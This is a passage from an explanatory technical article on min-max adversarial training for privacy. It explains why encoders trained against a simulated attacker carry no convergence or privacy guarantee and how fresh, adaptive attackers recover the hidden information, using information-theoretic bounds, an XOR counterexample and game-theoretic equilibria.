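# Min-max adversarial training for privacy: why it gives no convergence guarantee, and how adaptive attackers exploit the gap

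## The defender, the simulated attacker and the real attacker

Min-max adversarial training for privacy is a family of machine-learning methods for releasing data in a form that is useful for one purpose but hides something sensitive. The defender trains two neural networks against each other. One, the encoder, turns raw data into a list of numbers (the representation), and the defender releases only those numbers. The other simulates an attacker: it learns to recover the sensitive information from the representation, and the defender adjusts the encoder to make that harder. Since about 2015, researchers have tried the idea on photographs, text, census records and the predictions of trained models. The defender does not need to know which features of a face reveal a name, because the second network finds them. But the encoder is trained against only that one network, and anyone who later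 obtains its output can train a different one.

A phone app that previews hair dyes might use a cloud service to identify the user's current hair colour. The service needs the hair colour but must not learn whose face it is. Uploading the photo would reveal both, so the phone runs the encoder itself and uploads the representation. *Crafter* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a paper on protecting face data, describes this division of labour as a recent trend and attributes it to more capable devices and stricter privacy requirements. *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen, 2018) gives a similar example for text, in which a spam filter receives numerical representations of emails instead of the words. Those representations should reveal nothing about the user's correspondents, either to the company running the filter or to an eavesdropper.

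### Three networks and one objective

The hair-colour case needs three networks. The encoder $E$, with weights $\theta_E$, maps a photo $x$ to a representation $z = E(x)$. The task predictor, with weights $\theta_T$, takes $z$ and gives a probability for each hair colour. The simulated attacker, with weights $\theta_A$, takes the same $z$ and gives a probability for each person on a list of known people. The defender controls all three networks during training and has photos labelled with both hair colour and identity.

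Each of the two readers has a loss, a number that is low when the reader guesses well. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, averaged over the photos. With 1,000 people on the list, an attacker that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly, so its loss is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ and its success rate is at chance level, one in a thousand. An attacker that gives the right person a probability of 0.9 each time has a loss of about 0.1.

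Write $L_T$ for the predictor's loss and $L_A$ for the attacker's. The attacker's training lowers its own loss:

$$\min_{\theta_A} \; L_A(\theta_E, \theta_A)$$

The encoder and the predictor train together to lower the task loss minus a multiple of the attacker's loss:

$$\min_{\theta_E,\,\theta_T} \; L_T(\theta_E, \theta_T) - \lambda\, L_A(\theta_E, \theta_A)$$

The minus sign sets up the contest: whatever raises the attacker's loss lowers the encoder's objective. Since the two sides pull the same quantity in opposite directions, a single line covers both, and gives the method its name:

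$$\min_{\theta_E,\,\theta_T} \; \max_{\theta_A} \; L_T(\theta_E, \theta_T) - \lambda\, L_A(\theta_E, \theta_A)$$

*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) describes adversarial training for privacy as a game among three players and calls the third a proxy for an adversary that the encoder is never trained against.

The weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between usefulness and privacy. At zero, the defender gets an ordinary hair-colour classifier. At a very high value, the best encoder sends the same numbers for every photo, which is perfectly private but useless. Between these extremes, the result depends on how closely the task and the secret are related. If they are independent, as age and gender roughly are, the encoder can reach the best value of both terms at once, as Roy and Boddeti note. If they are related, as beards and gender are, it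 cannot. Hair colour and identity are also related, since knowing that a face has red hair shortens the list of candidates. Even an ideal encoder therefore leaves the attacker somewhat better off than chance.

Some designs replace the weight with a limit on how much the released data may differ from the original. *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy* (Huang, Kairouz and colleagues, 2017) limits the average difference and minimises the attacker's success within that limit.

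The minus sign also rewards the encoder for making the attacker wrong, and a reliably wrong answer is informative. If the secret is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the user wears a wig, an attacker that is always wrong becomes always right once somebody reverses its answers. Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, point out that a classifier can recover from confident mistakes in this way once the encoder stops changing. To prevent this, they update the encoder as if the true label were the opposite of the classifier's current prediction, which lowers the classifier's confidence whether it is right or wrong. Roy and Boddeti push the attacker's output towards equal probability for every answer.

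### One round of training

The simplest schedule alternates strictly between the two sides. Edwards and Storkey (2015) used it as their default in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. In the hair-colour case, a round begins with a small batch of labelled photos. The encoder turns them into representations, the attacker guesses an identity for each, and the training program computes the attacker's loss. The program then uses backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight in a network affects the loss. This gives the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The program moves the attacker's weights a small step in the opposite direction and leaves the encoder unchanged.

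The program then passes a second batch through with the attacker's weights fixed. It computes both losses and moves the weights of the encoder and predictor a small step in the direction that lowers $L_T - \lambda L_A$. The attacker is now slightly out of date, because it trained on the encoder's earlier outputs. In the next round, the attacker partly adjusts to the new outputs, and then the encoder changes again.

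Edwards and Storkey explain that the encoder gets only a weak gradient if the attacker is too good, and an uninformative one if the attacker is too poor. They tried skipping the attacker's turn when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and the other side's turn when that accuracy fell below one such as 60%, which sometimes helped. Other schedules give the attacker more training. Huang and colleagues train it for several passes over the data for each pass the encoder gets. Hamm (2017), in *Minimax Filter*, requires an approximately optimal attacker before every encoder step. Edwards and Storkey thought it "unrealistic" to expect to train the attacker to its best possible weights inside the loop.

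A device called the gradient reversal layer fuses the two half-rounds into one. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced it. The layer sits between the encoder and the attacker and has no weights of its own. When data flow forward, it copies its input unchanged. When gradients flow backward, it multiplies them by $-\lambda$. The attacker's weights lie on the far side of the layer, so they receive the ordinary gradient and the attacker improves. The encoder's weights lie on the near side and receive the reversed gradient, so the same backward pass changes the encoder in the direction that makes the attacker worse. With $\mu$ for the size of a step, the three updates are:

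$$\theta_E \leftarrow \theta_E - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial \theta_E} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \theta_E}\right)$$

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \theta_T - \mu\,\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial \theta_T} \qquad\qquad \theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A - \mu\,\frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \theta_A}$$

The practical gain is that any standard deep-learning package can run the whole contest as if it were training one network with two outputs.

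Ganin and Lempitsky also write that the procedure converges to a saddle point, a setting of the weights at which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The updates would stop at such a point, but the form of the gradient reversal layer does not guarantee that they reach one. Edwards and Storkey called their own alternating version a heuristic, gave no formal guarantee of convergence, and relied on the good results others had reported.

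### What the defences hide

The secret is most often an attribute, meaning a single fact about a person. Edwards and Storkey hid gender in census records while predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In *Generative Adversarial Privacy* (2018), Huang, Kairouz and colleagues hid gender in 1,940 grey-scale photographs of faces. Hamm treats identity as an attribute too, by numbering the people in a data set from 1 to $S$ and hiding the number. He also allows a narrower version, in which the attacker only has to distinguish one particular person from everyone else.

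An attacker may instead want to reconstruct the whole input. A face photo rebuilt from its representation reveals the person's identity, hair colour, age and anything else the picture shows. Coavoux and colleagues built a defence for the corresponding problem in text. Their simulated attacker is a network that reconstructs the original document character by character from its representation, and the encoder trains to raise that network's loss. Unlike with an attribute defence, the defender does not have to list the sensitive facts in advance. *LBFTI* (2026) describes what an attacker needs to rebuild faces from the representations that face-recognition systems store. The attacker feeds arbitrary face images into the target system, records the representation of each, and trains a network on the pairs to turn representations back into faces. One aim is to produce a face that passes the same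 system's identity check.

The remaining kind of secret concerns a model's training data. If a hospital trains a classifier on the records of its cancer patients, knowing that a patient's record was in the training set reveals the diagnosis. *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) applies the min-max game to this problem. The defender releases a classifier's predictions, and the classifier takes the encoder's place in the game. The simulated attacker receives a record, its true label and the classifier's output for it, and estimates the probability that the record was in the training set. It learns from records inside and outside the training set. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. The classifier trains to reduce its prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the attacker's gain.

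### Where the method came from

Edwards and Storkey trace the adversarial principle to a 1991 report by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a network learns to describe data by a string of independent binary digits. The idea returned in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another learns to tell it from real data. Ganin and Lempitsky used the idea for domain adaptation, so that a classifier trained on one collection of images, such as synthetic ones, would work on another, such as real photographs. Their second network guessed which collection an image came from, and the reversal layer removed that information from the representation.

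Inspired by this work, Edwards and Storkey applied the approach to fairness and privacy. Besides the census records, they used about 10,000 photographs of faces and printed text over half of the training images. Their model learned to remove the text without ever seeing the same photograph with and without it. Hamm published a first version of his minimax filter in the same year. The filter was meant to minimise the highest accuracy *any* adversary could reach. He acknowledged that the protection covers only the chosen inference tasks, holds only on average over the data, and may lapse if people come to regard some other attribute as sensitive. He added that the training algorithm is a heuristic when the networks are deep.

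Huang and colleagues followed in 2017 with generative adversarial privacy, which defines the best privacy mechanism as the equilibrium of the game, where neither player gains by changing its own move alone. They offered it as an alternative to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that holds against worst-case attackers but in their view often reduces usefulness too much.

Adversarial training for privacy inherited a hidden assumption from domain adaptation. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), the longer account of the reversal layer, states that its theory requires the second network to be able to compute every function the label predictor can compute. This is reasonable in domain adaptation because the label predictor is the network that will later read the representation, and the engineer chooses it, whereas a privacy defender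 does not choose the network that will read the representation.

Pittaluga and colleagues draw a similar contrast. Domain adaptation can use fairly simple adversaries, and the model only has to resist them during training. People who train generative adversarial networks rarely reach a point where neither network can improve, and often do not look for one. A privacy encoder, however, has to keep working against an adversary that continues to train after the encoder's own training has stopped.

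### The attacker who moves last

A privacy guarantee is a statement about every attacker. For the hair-colour app it would be that no one, whatever network they build, can identify the user from the representation much better than by guessing. Training produces a statement about one attacker. The relation between the two is simple. Fix the encoder, and let $a$ range over all possible attackers. Then, on the same population of photos,

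$$\min_{a} L_A(\theta_E, a) \;\le\; L_A(\theta_E, \theta_A)$$

The left side is the loss of the strongest attacker, which matters to the user. The right side is the loss of the simulated attacker, which the defender sees during training. The inequality means that the training loss can overstate the encoder's privacy but never understate it.

Nasr and colleagues write that "the adversary always has the upper hand" because he adapts his attack to a model that already exists. They then argue that their method guarantees privacy, since no attacker can design a better attack than the one the defender has anticipated. That would follow if the simulated attacker found the strongest attack. But their algorithm trains one attack network of one design for a fixed number of gradient steps before each change to the classifier, and the result may or may not be close to the strongest attack.

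During training, the encoder changes every round, and the simulated attacker gets only a few steps to adjust. The defender also chooses the simulated attacker's size and design, perhaps with limited computing power. A real attacker has none of these limits. The app is on millions of phones, so he can install it, encode photos of people whose names he knows, and collect as many labelled representations as he likes. The encoder is frozen by then, so he can train for as long as accuracy keeps rising and switch to a larger network if it stalls. If the company later ships a better encoder, the representations he has already stored don't change.

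To check the encoder before release, the defender does the same. They freeze the encoder, discard the simulated attacker and train a new one, called a *fresh attacker*, from scratch on the encoder's output. Coavoux and colleagues use a duplicate classifier that "simulates an attack during training", then measure privacy with a separate classifier of identical design, trained once the model is fixed. Pittaluga and colleagues train their fresh classifiers until the classifiers stop improving, and report that private information often becomes much easier to recover than the simulated attacker's score had suggested. The leakage is what a fresh attacker recovers beyond chance level.

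An *adaptive attack* is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces; *Crafter* describes it as a countermove against a known defence strategy. The simplest example is a fresh attacker, which uses only the frozen encoder. A determined attacker also reads the paper about the defence. If the encoder was trained against a small network, the attacker tries a large one. If the encoder was trained to hide identity from a classifier, the attacker can train a network to reconstruct the photo and look at the face.

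If a fresh attacker succeeds, the representation leaks, but if it fails, a different attacker might still succeed. Coavoux and colleagues acknowledge that a single attacker's performance is not enough evidence that a representation is safe, though they too evaluate with only one kind of network. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), a later attempt to stabilize Edwards and Storkey's training, ends by warning that an encoder that defeats a weak adversary may still fail against a strong one. It suggests that future work train against a series of increasingly strong adversaries, but the defender would still choose all of them.

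## Theory: what an exactly solved game would guarantee

If the defender could solve the game exactly, the simulated attacker would be the strongest possible against each encoder under consideration, and the defender would pick the encoder with the best balance between task performance and that attacker's loss. No real attacker could then achieve a lower loss than the simulated attacker did in training.

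### The lowest loss an attacker can reach

Write $S$ for the secret, such as the identity of the hair-colour app's user, and $Z$ for the representation. An attacker takes a representation $z$ and gives a probability $a(s \mid z)$ to each possible secret $s$. There are also true probabilities $P(s \mid z)$: among all the people whose photos produce $z$, the share whose secret is $s$. The attacker's average loss over the population splits into two parts:

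$$L_A = \mathbb{E}[-\ln a(S \mid Z)] = H(S \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}_Z\big[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid Z)\,\|\,a(\cdot \mid Z)\big)\big]$$

The first part, $H(S \mid Z) = \mathbb{E}[-\ln P(S \mid Z)]$, is the conditional entropy. It measures how uncertain someone remains about the secret after seeing the representation and using it perfectly, and it depends only on the encoder. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and zero only when the two agree. So no attacker has a loss below $H(S \mid Z)$, and an attacker that outputs the true probabilities reaches it. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a yes-or-no secret, and Huang and colleagues derive the same result when setting up generative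 adversarial privacy.

Before anyone sees the representation, the uncertainty about the secret is $H(S)$, which the defender cannot change. The difference between the two uncertainties is the mutual information:

$$I(S;Z) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$$

An encoder that raises the strongest attacker's loss therefore lowers the mutual information by the same amount. If the task predictor is unrestricted too, its lowest loss is $H(Y \mid Z)$, where $Y$ is the task label, and the three-network game shrinks to a problem with only the encoder left in it:

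$$\min_{E} \; H(Y \mid Z) - \lambda\, H(S \mid Z)$$

If the 1,000 people on the app's list are split evenly among ten hair colours, an ideal encoder might send only the hair colour. The strongest attacker then has a loss of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, compared with $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ for random guessing. The difference, $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, is the mutual information. The attacker names the right person one time in a hundred, ten times the chance rate, and no network can do better.

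Zhao and colleagues turn the entropy into a minimum error rate. Their argument, for a yes-or-no secret, is short. Someone who knows the attacker's guess and also knows whether the guess is wrong knows the secret. So the uncertainty that remains after the guess is at most the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong. If the attacker errs with probability $t$, that uncertainty is at most $h(t) = -t \log_2 t - (1-t)\log_2(1-t)$, measured in bits (one bit is 0.693 of the natural units, called nats, used so far). The attacker calculated the guess from $Z$, and calculation cannot add information about $S$, so the remaining uncertainty is also at least $H(S \mid Z)$. Hence $h(t) \ge H(S \mid Z)$. If half a bit of uncertainty remains, every attacker is wrong at least 11% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also give a formula that is easier to calculate but looser:

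$$\Pr(\text{error}) \;\ge\; \frac{H^*}{2\log_2(6/H^*)}, \qquad H^* = H(S \mid Z) \text{ in bits}$$

At half a bit, it gives 7%.

Even this guarantee assumes that the attacker has no information about the secret other than the representation, so an attacker who also knows where the phone was that evening can do better. The guarantee is also an average, so it can hide a complete loss of privacy for a few people. For example, an encoder could reveal the identities of ten of the 1,000 users and send one identical set of numbers for everyone else. The conditional entropy would be $0.99 \ln 990 \approx 6.83$ nats, against 6.91 for perfect privacy. The mutual information would therefore be under 0.08 nats, close to the ideal of zero, even though ten people would have no privacy at all.

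Researchers still use this reasoning to justify adversarial training. *RESFL* (2025), a paper on training a shared model across many devices, applies it to the gradient reversal layer: as $I(S;Z)$ falls to zero, the lowest possible error in guessing one of $K$ classes rises to $1 - 1/K$, which is chance level when the classes are equally common. The implication is correct, but its premise concerns the best possible attacker rather than the one classifier in the training loop.

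### Why a weak attacker makes leakage look small

Since the simulated attacker's loss is never below $H(S \mid Z)$, subtracting it from $H(S)$ gives a measure of leakage that can only be too small:

$$H(S) - L_A(\theta_E, \theta_A) \;\le\; I(S;Z)$$

The measured leakage is a lower bound on the true leakage, but a privacy guarantee requires an upper bound. The difference between the true and measured leakage is exactly the divergence term from the first equation, which the defender cannot calculate without knowing the true probabilities.

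Fairness research has the same problem because it uses the same game to remove race or gender from representations, so that later decisions cannot depend on them. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) proposed an adversarial estimate of the mutual information and noted that it becomes a true upper bound only as the adversary approaches global optimality. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) objects that adversarial methods minimise a lower bound on the mutual information at each step, and that the gap can be arbitrarily bad when the set of adversaries is restricted, "as it must be in practice". In its experiments, evaluation with such adversaries could pass unfair representations as fair. For this reason, the experiments in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*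 (2025) use an upper bound that does not need adversarial training, at the risk of a less expressive representation.

A small example shows how large the gap can be. Let the representation be two independent fair coin flips, $Z = (z_1, z_2)$, each 0 or 1. Let the secret $S$ be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the flips differ and 0 otherwise. The two flips determine the secret, so $H(S \mid Z) = 0$ and the mutual information is as large as possible, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

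Now train a linear attacker, which computes $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + b$ and squashes the result into a probability that $S = 1$. Each flip on its own has no relation to the secret: when $z_1 = 1$, the secret is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the same goes for $z_2$. At $w_1 = w_2 = b = 0$ the slope of the loss is therefore zero in every direction. The loss of a linear attacker is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so a flat point is the global minimum. The best linear attacker gives a probability of one half every time, and its loss is 0.693, exactly at chance level. (A linear rule can get three of the four cases right, for instance by guessing 1 whenever either flip is 1. But it makes a confident mistake on the fourth, and the cross-entropy loss punishes that too heavily for training to settle there.)

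A network with two hidden units does much better. Let the first unit compute $h_1 = \max(0,\, z_1 + z_2)$ and the second $h_2 = \max(0,\, z_1 + z_2 - 1)$. The combination $h_1 - 2h_2$ is the secret:

| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Secret $S$ | Linear attacker's probability that $S=1$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
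| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Scaling up this network's output can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero. A defender who trained against the linear attacker would have measured no leakage, even though the leakage is total.

Further training would not help either. With both weights at zero, the linear attacker's output does not depend on the representation, so the encoder receives zero gradient. The linear attacker's loss is already as high as the encoder can make it. Training can even push an encoder towards such a code. If a photo contains some irrelevant random bit $R$, perhaps from sensor noise, the encoder can release $R$ together with the XOR of $R$ and $S$, which in effect encrypts the secret $S$ and releases the key $R$ with it.

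In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues could not guarantee finding the true $H^*$ for a deep network, so they put the loss of the best attacker they had trained into the error formula. The formula's value rises with the loss, so a weak attacker produces a floor that is too high. For the XOR code, the linear attacker's loss is one bit, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 19% for *every* attacker, although the two-unit network makes no errors. Zhao and colleagues report that their floors held for all the representation-learning methods they tried, on census records and face photographs. But they checked the floors against the errors of attackers they had trained, and a stronger attacker could still have an error rate below them.

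*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines the information a restricted attacker can use, relative to a stated family of predictors. With no restriction on the family, the definition reduces to mutual information. For example, intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans even when no one can read them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that a highly nonlinear code can hold a lot of total information and little usable information. In these terms, adversarial training minimises the information usable by the simulated attacker's family, which can be a sensible goal if real attackers have the same limits. Cryptographers also assume a limit on the attacker's computing power, but they set it far beyond what an attacker could plausibly reach, whereas two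 extra units are enough to break the XOR code.

### Why the order of moves matters

*Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) describes a related contest, in which an attacker alters images slightly to fool a classifier, as a leader-follower game. One player commits first, and the other responds knowing that choice. The paper applies the same description to privacy, with the encoder as the leader, because the privacy mechanism may be public knowledge, and the attacker as the follower. A privacy defender needs the Stackelberg solution, which is the leader's best first move against a follower who responds as well as possible.

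The order would not matter if both orders always gave the same result, but in general they do not. In terms of the attacker's loss,

$$\max_{E} \min_{a} L_A \;\le\; \min_{a} \max_{E} L_A$$

On the left, the encoder commits first and the attacker adapts; the order is reversed on the right. The attacker does at least as well moving second as moving first.

Suppose the secret is a fair yes-or-no bit, and the encoder can only send it unchanged or reversed. An attacker who sees which option the defender chose recovers the secret every time, with a loss of 0. An attacker who must commit before the choice can do no better in the worst case than predict a probability of one half, with a loss of 0.693. These two losses are the left and right sides of the inequality. The representation reveals the secret completely in both cases, but it looks private when the attacker must commit first.

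Alternating training mixes the two orders, since each side adapts to the other in turn. In the toy game, the encoder could reverse the bit whenever the attacker caught up, so neither side would settle. The next section covers such games without an equilibrium. The average loss during such a run could look reassuring, but once the defender releases one frozen encoder, the order is fixed and the attacker moves last.

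Hamm and Mehra tested the difference on images of handwritten digits, using a neural network as the attacker that altered the images. They compared a classifier from ordinary alternating training with one from a leader-follower algorithm, in which the defender takes into account how the attacker will respond to each step. The two did about equally well against the smallest alterations, but with the largest, the classifier from alternating training misread 89.7% of the altered images and the one from the leader-follower algorithm misread 36.4%. Hamm and Mehra ran no such experiment on privacy, so the difference may not be the same size there.

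Their results also show that a correct solution can protect against only a narrow set of attacks. They trained one classifier against attacks that follow the gradient of its loss in a single step. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, these attacks caused an error rate of only 2.5%. A trained attack network under the same limit caused 49.8%. Hamm and Mehra conclude that a minimax defence will not hold against attacks from outside the class it was trained on, and that a large class makes training harder.

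### A bound for a stated class of attackers

One approach is to accept the restriction and prove something about the restricted class, as Hamm does in the paper on minimax filters. He fixes three families in advance: the defender's encoders, the attackers, and the task predictors. The defender then has to learn from $N$ sampled records and wants the result to hold for people outside the sample.

Hamm's theorem assumes that the encoder is deterministic, that the networks' outputs vary smoothly with their weights, that the weights stay within a bounded region, and that the sampled records come from the same population as future users. These assumptions are fairly mild for a learning theorem. The theorem also assumes that the defender finds the exact solution of the game on the sample, which is hard to do in practice.

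Write $J$ for the joint loss, which is the task loss times a weight $\rho$, minus the attacker's loss. Hamm first shows that the solution found on the sample and the ideal solution on the whole population differ in joint loss by at most twice the largest gap, over all possible weights, between a loss on the sample and the same loss on the population. He then bounds that gap by the Rademacher complexity of the families, a measure of how well they can fit purely random labels. For linear encoders and linear classifiers, with weights of length at most 1, the result is explicit:

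$$\big|J(\text{solution on the sample}) - J(\text{ideal solution})\big| \;\le\; \frac{4(1+\rho)\,\alpha\, r}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $r$ is the length of the longest input vector, and $\alpha$ is the most the loss can change when a classifier's output changes by one unit (1 for the usual logistic loss). With $\rho = \alpha = r = 1$, the bound is $8/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 records it is 0.8, which is useless because the range from perfect recovery to chance is 0.693 for a balanced yes-or-no secret. With 10,000 records it is 0.08, and with a million it is 0.008.

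This guarantee extends to new people. Because the argument covers all weights at once, no attacker in the family can do much better on future users than the best one does on the sample. It gives no protection against attackers outside the family. If the family is linear and the encoder has found the XOR code, the bound shrinks towards zero as records accumulate, but the encoder still leaks everything to a network with two hidden units. A larger family would cover more attackers, but it would be more complex, so the defender would need more records and the game would be harder to solve exactly.

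### What hiding the secret costs the task

Hiding an attribute can also reduce accuracy, however strong the networks are. Zhao and colleagues measure hiding by the encoder's *attribute inference advantage*, $\mathrm{Adv}$. This is the largest difference any attacker can achieve between how often it answers "yes" for people who have the attribute and how often for people who don't. Zero means that every attacker is guessing, and one means that some attacker is always right. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (2024) uses the same worst-case idea in a defence that must also resist altered inputs.

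Suppose the task is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the secret is gender. In the records Zhao and colleagues used, 31% of one gender and 11% of the other earn that much. If the representation hides gender perfectly, it has the same distribution for both groups, so any predictor that uses it must predict high income at the same rate for both. The two groups' error rates then add up to at least the difference between 31% and 11%, about 0.20. With a perfectly private encoder, the average error across the two groups is therefore at least 10%, even with unlimited data and computing power.

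The theorem of Zhao and colleagues covers imperfect hiding as well. Write $d$ for the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups' task labels, a measure of how different two distributions are that runs from 0 to 1. If the advantage is no greater than $d^2$, every task predictor satisfies

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d - \sqrt{\mathrm{Adv}}\big)^2$$

where $\text{Err}_0$ and $\text{Err}_1$ are the error rates in the two groups. Allowing the attacker more advantage lowers the floor. For gender and income with perfect hiding, the formula gives only about 0.02, a tenth of the floor from the direct argument. The direct argument uses a step from inside the theorem's own proof, and it also extends to imperfect hiding: the two error rates add up to at least the difference between the groups' income rates, minus the advantage.

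Neither floor depends on how the defender trains the encoder, so both apply even to an exactly solved game.

### Toy cases where the optimum is known

Huang and colleagues used synthetic data so that they would know the exact solution and could check whether training comes close to it. Their defender alters a public value, within a set limit, and releases the result while trying to hide a related private value.

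In the first case, both values are single bits, and they agree 75% of the time. The defender may flip the public bit in at most a share $D$ of the records. When the public bit is 0 or 1 equally often and the defender looks only at that bit, the best defence limits the strongest attacker's accuracy to $0.75 - 0.5D$, until it reaches 50% at $D = 0.5$. If the defender may also look at the private bit, a small linear program gives the optimal defence, which is better still. Huang and colleagues trained the two players on 10,000 invented records, then tested the trained defence against an ideal attacker who knows the true probabilities and the defence. The attacker's accuracy was within about 3% of what the optimal defence would have allowed.

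In the second case, the public value is a number that clusters around −3 for people with one private value and around 3 for the others. The defender can shift each cluster and add random noise to it, which gives four numbers to learn. The table shows the accuracy of an ideal attacker at several limits on the average squared alteration. Both clusters have the same spread here.

| Share of people with private value 1 | Limit on alteration | Ideal attacker, learned defence | Ideal attacker, optimal defence |
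|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| 50% | 5 | 76.4% | 76.0% |
| 50% | 9 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 3 | 92.1% | 86.5% |
| 75% | 4 | 83.6% | 80.2% |
| 75% | 7 | 75.0% | 75.0% |

At a limit of 9 with equal groups, the learned defence moved each cluster by 3, so the two clusters coincided and the attacker could only guess at random. The worst result came with unequal groups at a limit of 3, where training fell more than five points short of the optimum. The "optimal" defence here is the best one that shifts the clusters and adds Gaussian noise, so another kind of defence might do better.

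I think these are good tests of the idea but weak evidence about its use in practice. The learned defences had at most four adjustable numbers, and the attacker read a single bit or a single number, so a small network could get close to the ideal attacker. Nobody can check an encoder for face photos this way, because nobody knows the true probability of each identity given the encoder's output.

Later work moved towards real data and no longer had an exact solution as a benchmark. Chen, Kairouz and Rajagopal (2018), in *Understanding Compressive Adversarial Privacy*, first restricted both players to linear operations. They relaxed the game into a convex problem, which standard solvers can handle, and found an equilibrium. Their data came from Irish smart meters, and the secret was the floor area of the home. With the full set of 23 consumption features, a linear attacker explained 80% of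 the variation in floor area. After compression to 18 dimensions, it explained about 1%. For face photos, they switched to neural networks for both players, noted that the equilibrium is then difficult to find because the objectives are not convex, and used a heuristic instead.

In *Finding Solutions to Generative Adversarial Privacy*, Kim, Kong and Jeong (2018) tried to hide gender in photographs of hands from a convolutional network attacker. The attacker's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 58.7%, but the attacker was fixed. They did not observe convergence, which they attributed to limited time and computing power.

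## Theory: why the game may have no equilibrium

Some games have no equilibrium for training to converge to, however long it runs. When Kim, Kong and Jeong's training on photographs of hands did not converge, they blamed limited time and computing power. They may have been right, but a missing equilibrium could also explain the failure. Roy and Boddeti write that the ordinary adversarial method can prevent leakage only if an equilibrium exists and the training procedure reaches it.

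### Three kinds of solution

Write $d$ for all the weights the defender controls (encoder and task predictor), $a$ for the attacker's weights, and $V(d,a) = L_T - \lambda L_A$ for the shared objective. The defender wants $V$ low and the attacker wants it high. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(d^*, a^*)$ from which neither side gains by moving alone:

$$V(d^*, a) \;\le\; V(d^*, a^*) \;\le\; V(d, a^*) \qquad \text{for all } d \text{ and } a$$

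The left inequality means that no other attacker does better against this encoder, and the right inequality means that no other encoder does better against this attacker. A *local* Nash equilibrium only has to satisfy these inequalities for weights within some small distance of $d^*$ and $a^*$.

In the same notation, the Stackelberg solution is the $d$ that does best against its own strongest attacker:

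$$\phi(d) = \max_a V(d,a), \qquad d^* \text{ minimises } \phi$$

Every Nash equilibrium is also a Stackelberg solution, because $\phi(d^*) = V(d^*,a^*) \le V(d,a^*) \le \phi(d)$. So a defender who found a Nash equilibrium would have the best worst-case encoder, and no attacker in the simulated attacker's family could score higher than the simulated one. A local equilibrium guarantees neither. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) points out that a local equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from a true one, and that a strong opponent may then be able to exploit it. A fresh attacker starts from new random weights, so it need not stay close to the simulated one.

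Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) note in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that a Stackelberg solution always exists if $V$ is continuous and the weights lie in a closed, bounded region. These conditions do not guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

### When the order of moves stops mattering

Moving second never hurts the attacker. John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives conditions under which both orders of play give the same value and a Nash equilibrium exists. Each side's set of possible moves must be closed, bounded and convex (the average of two moves is also a move), and $V$ must be continuous, convex in the defender's move and concave in the attacker's.

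Neural networks do not meet the last condition, as the two-unit network that broke the XOR code shows. Swapping its hidden units, along with the weights attached to them, gives different weights that compute the same function, so both versions recover the secret every time. If $V$ were concave in the attacker's weights, a network halfway between the two would do at least as well. But averaging the weights makes both hidden units compute $\max(0,\, z_1+z_2-0.5)$ and gives each an output weight of −0.5. For the four inputs, this network's outputs are 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, while the secrets are 0, 1, 1 and 0. All four outputs are closer to 0 than to 1, so the averaged network is wrong on two of the four inputs.

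Oliehoek and colleagues argue that the standard existence results do not cover generative adversarial networks (GANs) because those results require convexity and concavity in the networks' weights. The original GAN paper proved that an equilibrium exists, but its proof assumes that the players can choose any probability distribution, rather than treating them as networks with weights.

Domain-adversarial training uses the same three networks as a privacy defence. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, note that its losses are neither convex nor concave, so a Nash equilibrium need not exist. They also show that the answer can depend on who counts as a player. Take three numbers $\omega_1$, $\omega_2$ and $\omega_3$, which stand for the predictor, the encoder and the opponent, and let the objective be

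$$J = 2\,\omega_1\omega_2 + \frac{\omega_1^2 + \omega_2^2}{2} - \frac{\omega_3^2}{2}$$

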